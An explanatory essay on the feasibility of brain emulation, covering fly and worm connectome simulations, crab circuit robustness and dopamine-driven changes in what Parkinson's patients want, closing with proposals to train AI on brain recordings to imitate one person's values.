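Brain emulation depends on *scale separation*, the hope that below some level the details stop mattering. Physicists can predict how a laser's beam grows and fades without tracking its individual atoms. Turbulent water has no such cut-off, so nobody can predict the large swirls without also simulating the small ones. In a brain, the cut-off might be at the synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. Engineers could then replace the synapse's chemistry with a simple rule for how strongly it transmits. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if no cut-off exists, brain emulation is infeasible. They also note, as a warning sign, that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it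 senses.

The right cut-off could depend on what the copy is for. For example, a model that left out tiredness might recall all of Ana's cases perfectly but never write the kind of harsh ruling she writes at the end of a long day. The hospital would be glad to have tiredness left out, but it might regret other omissions.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who attended the workshop, later denied that the document was a roadmap. In MIRI's *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he complains that it deals almost entirely with scanning structure and neglects "system identification", which means working out the rules an unknown system follows. He considers this fundamental to any question about levels of detail. Later work on flies largely supports him.

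### Maps without recordings

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten complete connectomes of the worm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, and several for the fruit fly. In September 2026, researchers published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* calls it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

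The largest piece of human brain mapped this finely is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. People had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. Mapping all 86 billion neurons of a human brain at $100 each would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace.

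Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its structure because the brain has to stay alive and working during the recording, while machines can take years to slice and photograph a dead one. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best attempts cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, and most are too slow to capture every time a neuron fires. In mice, the largest recordings cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. In people, single neurons have been recorded only in tiny volumes of the brain, in clinical settings.

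For large brains, researchers will probably have wiring diagrams long before they have matching recordings of activity. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers will have to learn to infer neurons' behavior from their structure and molecules. They also say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The candidates include hormones, non-neuronal cells, and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Most current models leave out neuromodulators.

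*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of the same work, sets minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, distinguish cell types, and run on the timescale at which neurons fire. A model that meets these requirements is not necessarily faithful, but its faithfulness becomes worth measuring.

### What wiring predicts in a fly

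The simplest test of scale separation is to simulate a connectome with almost nothing else added. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did this for the fruit fly's central brain, using 127,400 neurons and a prediction of which neurotransmitter each one releases. Every neuron in the model follows the same rule. Let v be its voltage above the resting level and g the input it is receiving, both in millivolts. With time in milliseconds,

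dv/dt = (g − v)/20 and dg/dt = −g/5,

so both fade unless new signals arrive. If v reaches 7, the neuron fires and resets. Each firing adds 0.275 to g in a downstream neuron for every synapse between the two, or subtracts it if the connection is inhibitory. With these numbers, about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire. The 0.275 was the only value the researchers had to tune, and they took the rest from earlier measurements and models.

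When the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly extend its feeding tube. Ten of them did, as did four others that the model had missed. The model was therefore right about 101 types, but always predicting "no movement" would have been right about 92. Across all 164 predictions the researchers could test, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this experiment.

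One correct prediction is more persuasive than the percentages. In the model, a certain class of taste neuron suppressed feeding, although earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. When Shiu and colleagues activated the neurons in real flies, the flies ate less readily, as the model predicted.

The model did badly where the wiring diagram omits something important. Its neurons are silent until stimulated, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect. The model also failed on a cell type called Usnea, which flies need for normal feeding. The researchers disrupted a gene for making neuropeptides, a kind of neuromodulator, in these cells, which had the same effect on the flies as silencing the cells. Usnea probably works at least partly through chemical signals that a count of synapses does not capture.

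*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) models 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The connectome supplied the wiring but left 734 values unknown, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. The researchers used deep learning to find values that let the network detect motion in videos, without showing it recordings of neural activity. For 32 cell types, experiments had already established whether the cell responds more to light or to darkness, and the median prediction was right for all 32. Models with the same wiring but random values also predicted responses to light and darkness well, but they poorly predicted which cells respond to which direction of motion.

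The team trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task. In real flies, neurons called T4c respond to upward motion. Some of the models reproduced this (average task error 5.297), others had T4c cells that preferred downward motion (5.316), and in a third group the cells had no preference (5.357). The first two errors differ by less than half a percent, though the cells respond to opposite directions. D'Amour and colleagues found the same underspecification in ordinary machine learning, and sharing a wiring diagram did not remove it here. More accurate models did tend to have more realistic cells, and keeping only the models whose T4c cells preferred upward motion was enough to make the predictions for two other cell types correct.

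Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a general theory of this in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. A "teacher" network stands for the real brain, and a "student" network has the same wiring but unknown settings for its neurons and synapses. They found that a connectome often does not determine the activity of a network that performs a given task. According to the abstract of Beiran's talk, listed by World Wide (2024), recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity, and the theory can identify the most useful neurons to record. The number needed depends mainly on how many independent patterns the activity contains, and much less on network size.

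This is encouraging for emulation, because nobody will record 86 billion neurons. But these are only the patterns that occur during the task. Recordings of Ana working on ordinary files might determine how her emulation handles such files, but not what it would do with the new lung drug.

Some evidence also suggests that a closer internal match helps in new conditions. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compared standard networks to ones with more realistic features, such as neurons that fire in spikes and structured connections between excitatory and inhibitory cells. Some of these features improved predictions of what would happen when researchers used light to interfere with neurons, both in simulated data and in living mice.

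### Flies that walk on screen

In March 2026, millions of people saw a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. Online posts called it an uploaded fly. Eon Systems, the company that made it, whose team includes Shiu, soon published a more modest account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026).

The virtual fly's simulation repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds. Simulated tastes and dust stimulate sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. The software then reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body, and uses it to turn the fly, speed it up, or start it grooming or feeding. The leg movements come from separate controllers that engineers trained to imitate real flies. Eon's team chose the links between brain and body by hand, somewhat arbitrarily, and described the visual activity as "decorative"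 for now. They also said hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which supports research on brain emulation, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body model with walking built in can make almost any signal look like behaviour, perhaps even the output of a random number generator. It wants researchers to judge an emulation by whether its internal activity matches the animal's, and to say whether the model carries the memories of any individual. Neither Eon's fly nor any other fly model described here carries an individual's memories.

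*The digital sphinx* (2026), by Tuthill and three colleagues, tested this objection experimentally. They connected the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly's body. A separate network, trained with rewards, translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulation walked very much like a fly but provided no insight into worms or flies.

More virtual flies appeared in September, after the release of the male connectome, including one that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined those with public code. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he reports that most did not run a complete loop from sensation to movement, and that the Beat Saber player worked only on the one track used to train it. He also gives a reason to be cautious about the better fly models, which is that fly brains are very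 similar from one fly to the next and their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends much more on learning.

Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus, who helped to produce the male connectome, presented a more careful model in November. According to the Chinese news article *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), they connected each of a fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and did the same for thousands of sensory bristles and other receptors. When they prompted the virtual fly to turn, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord showed activity like that of living flies making similar movements. Stimulating those neurons while the virtual fly walked forward also made it turn. This is better evidence than a realistic gait because the researchers checked the neural activity.

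A human emulation could easily mislead people, as the virtual flies did. Suppose engineers emulated part of Ana's brain and used a language model to turn its activity into written rulings. The language model could write a fluent ruling in her style on its own, so the text would not show whether the emulated tissue had contributed anything. The hospital could test this by swapping in data from someone else's brain. If the rulings stayed the same, they did not depend on anything specific to Ana's brain.

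### Crab circuits under stress

The closest biological parallel to Ana's imitation is a group of about 30 neurons that controls a crab's stomach. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which several kinds of neuron fire in a fixed order about once a second. The circuit keeps producing this rhythm in a dish, and Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University has studied it for decades.

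Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of this circuit. The versions had the same basic layout but differed in the strengths of their synapses and their mix of ion channels, the pores that let charged particles into and out of a neuron. About 450,000 of them produced a rhythm within the range measured in real animals. The settings of these versions varied widely, so very little could be inferred about a version's settings from its normal rhythm.

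Real crabs also differ from one another in these settings, and heat makes the differences more visible. Marder's group had found in 2010 that warming the circuit from 7 to 23 °C made the rhythm about four times faster but hardly changed the relative timing of its neurons. In *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes* (2012), Tang, Taylor and colleagues kept crabs at 7, 11 or 19 °C for at least three weeks, then removed the circuits and warmed them. Up to 23 °C, circuits from all three groups behaved alike. Above that, the timing varied much more from animal to animal, and circuits from the cold-water crabs became less regular than those from the warm-water ones. At more extreme temperatures the circuits "crashed", losing their rhythm, but it returned when they cooled.

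Acidity had a similar effect. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) tested the circuit from pH 5.5 (acidic) to pH 10.4 (strongly alkaline). The rhythm was generally robust between pH 6.1 and 8.8, but outside that range it often broke down, and circuits from different animals responded differently.

Nobody who watched these circuits at 11 °C could have predicted which would fail first. Similarly, testing two copies of Ana on a hundred ordinary files may not reveal that their internal settings differ.

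But the crab results are also reassuring. The rhythm held its timing over a range of 16 degrees despite all the hidden variation, so a copy with somewhat wrong settings might still rule as Ana would on nearly every file. Marder's group could find the rhythm's limit of 23 °C by turning up the heat, but nobody knows what the equivalent limit would be for an ethics adviser. A rhythm is also much simpler than a value. The experiments show that identical behaviour in familiar conditions can hide differences that matter later, but they don't show how often this would happen with moral judgments.

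### Drugs that change what people want

A wiring diagram of the brain omits chemical activity that can affect what a person wants. Parkinson's disease kills neurons that make dopamine, a neuromodulator involved in movement and reward. To relieve the symptoms, doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which activate the brain's dopamine receptors. Some patients then begin to gamble compulsively, though their memories and skills are largely intact.

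Weintraub and colleagues (2010), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease*, studied 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. Of these patients, 5.0% had a gambling problem, 5.7% bought things compulsively, 4.3% had binge-eating disorder, and 3.5% showed compulsive sexual behaviour. Altogether, 13.6% had at least one of the four. The rate was 17.1% among patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% among the rest.

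A survey at one moment can't show that the drugs caused the disorders, since the patients who took them may have differed in other ways. Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients over several years. They estimated that about 52% of those who had ever taken an agonist would develop such a disorder within five years, against 12% of those who never had. The disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking the drug. So the drug is the likely cause, and much of the change seems to be reversible rather than the result of permanent rewiring.

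It is less clear whether the drug changes a patient's *values*. Many of these patients are ashamed of their gambling and would not endorse it on reflection, so the drug may have created a strong desire that their values oppose. Others see nothing wrong with their gambling while they are taking the drug. In both cases, somebody who relied on the patient's decisions would get different decisions from before, even though the patient has the same past and abilities.

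This is a problem for anyone who hopes to emulate Ana from a static scan. Electron microscopy, the usual method, shows where the synapses are but very little about which receptors they carry. The amount of dopamine in a living brain also changes from moment to moment. Engineers would have to choose a dopamine level for the emulation, and a wrong choice might make it more willing than Ana to accept risky treatments, even if it kept all her memories and skills and did well on a memory test.

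Better scans could solve part of this. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, and it preserves labels that identify particular molecules. Levels 5 and 6 of the 2008 scale include chemical modulation and neurotransmitter concentrations, so this evidence counts against copying only the wiring, not against emulation in general. But even a perfect molecular scan would record Ana's brain in a single state, perhaps an unusual one, and the engineers would still need to know how one state leads to another. *Connectomes* (2026), a review, similarly describes each of today's simulations as "a twin of the wiring", run in one state under assumed dynamics, rather than a twin of the living brain.

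### Training on brain recordings

Nobody can scan Ana's brain in enough detail, so engineers might try to get part of the benefit by recording it while she works. Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes one way to do this, which uses older and older recordings.

A recording from the morning of a ruling might show that Ana was tired or in low spirits. One from the previous month would contain only what is fairly stable about her, assuming the network could find it. The hope is that as the easy clues disappear, the imitator has to reproduce more of the thinking that leads from Ana's state to her decision.

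As the recordings became less useful, however, the network could instead learn to ignore them and predict her rulings from the files alone, which would make it an ordinary behaviour clone. Wyeth has not worked out how fast to age the recordings, and he looks to theories of how neural networks generalise for a rule. He thinks a rough rule could be enough, provided the system's abilities do not extend to new situations much further than its alignment does, because the engineers would then get several tries. He also expects a pure imitator to be much less efficient than the AI that companies already build, which would give developers a reason to choose something else.

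Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) surveyed a wider range of ideas in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer. These ideas include building detailed digital models of sensory systems, inferring what the brain is optimizing for, and training AI models on brain data. The argument for training on brain data is that a recording supplies thousands of measurements of how a brain arrived at a choice, while the choice alone supplies one small piece of information.

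Several experiments show that brain data can improve a model. Li and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier to treat two pictures as similar when neurons in a mouse's visual cortex responded to them similarly. The classifier became more accurate on noisy images and on images altered to cause errors. Dapello and colleagues (2022) trained a vision model to match brain recordings from monkeys. The model made fewer errors on images altered to cause them, and its pattern of answers became more like that of humans. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) trained speech models to predict brain scans of people listening to stories, and the models got better at tasks that depend on meaning.

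Later results are stronger, but they raise a difficulty for anyone who wants to copy one person. In 2025, Moussa and Toneva trained a speech model on scans from several people at once, after which it needed about a fifth as much data to predict a new person's brain activity. In the same year, Wang and colleagues published a model of the visual cortex trained on recordings from many mice. It could predict a new mouse's responses after relatively little further training. Both models learned quickly about a new individual because brains have much in common. An imitation of Ana has to capture what she doesn't share with other advisers, and the digital twins that Peng's team built from survey answers were weakest on such individual differences.

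These experiments concern seeing and hearing, and none tested whether brain data helps a model act on anyone's values. That remains a conjecture, but researchers could test it without a whole-brain scan. They could record the brains of fifty people as they judge difficult medical cases, then train two imitators of each person, one with the recordings and one without. Both imitators would then judge a new kind of case without any recordings. If the imitator trained with recordings was better at predicting its own person's decisions, including those that differed from the majority's, Wyeth's idea would have its first real support.
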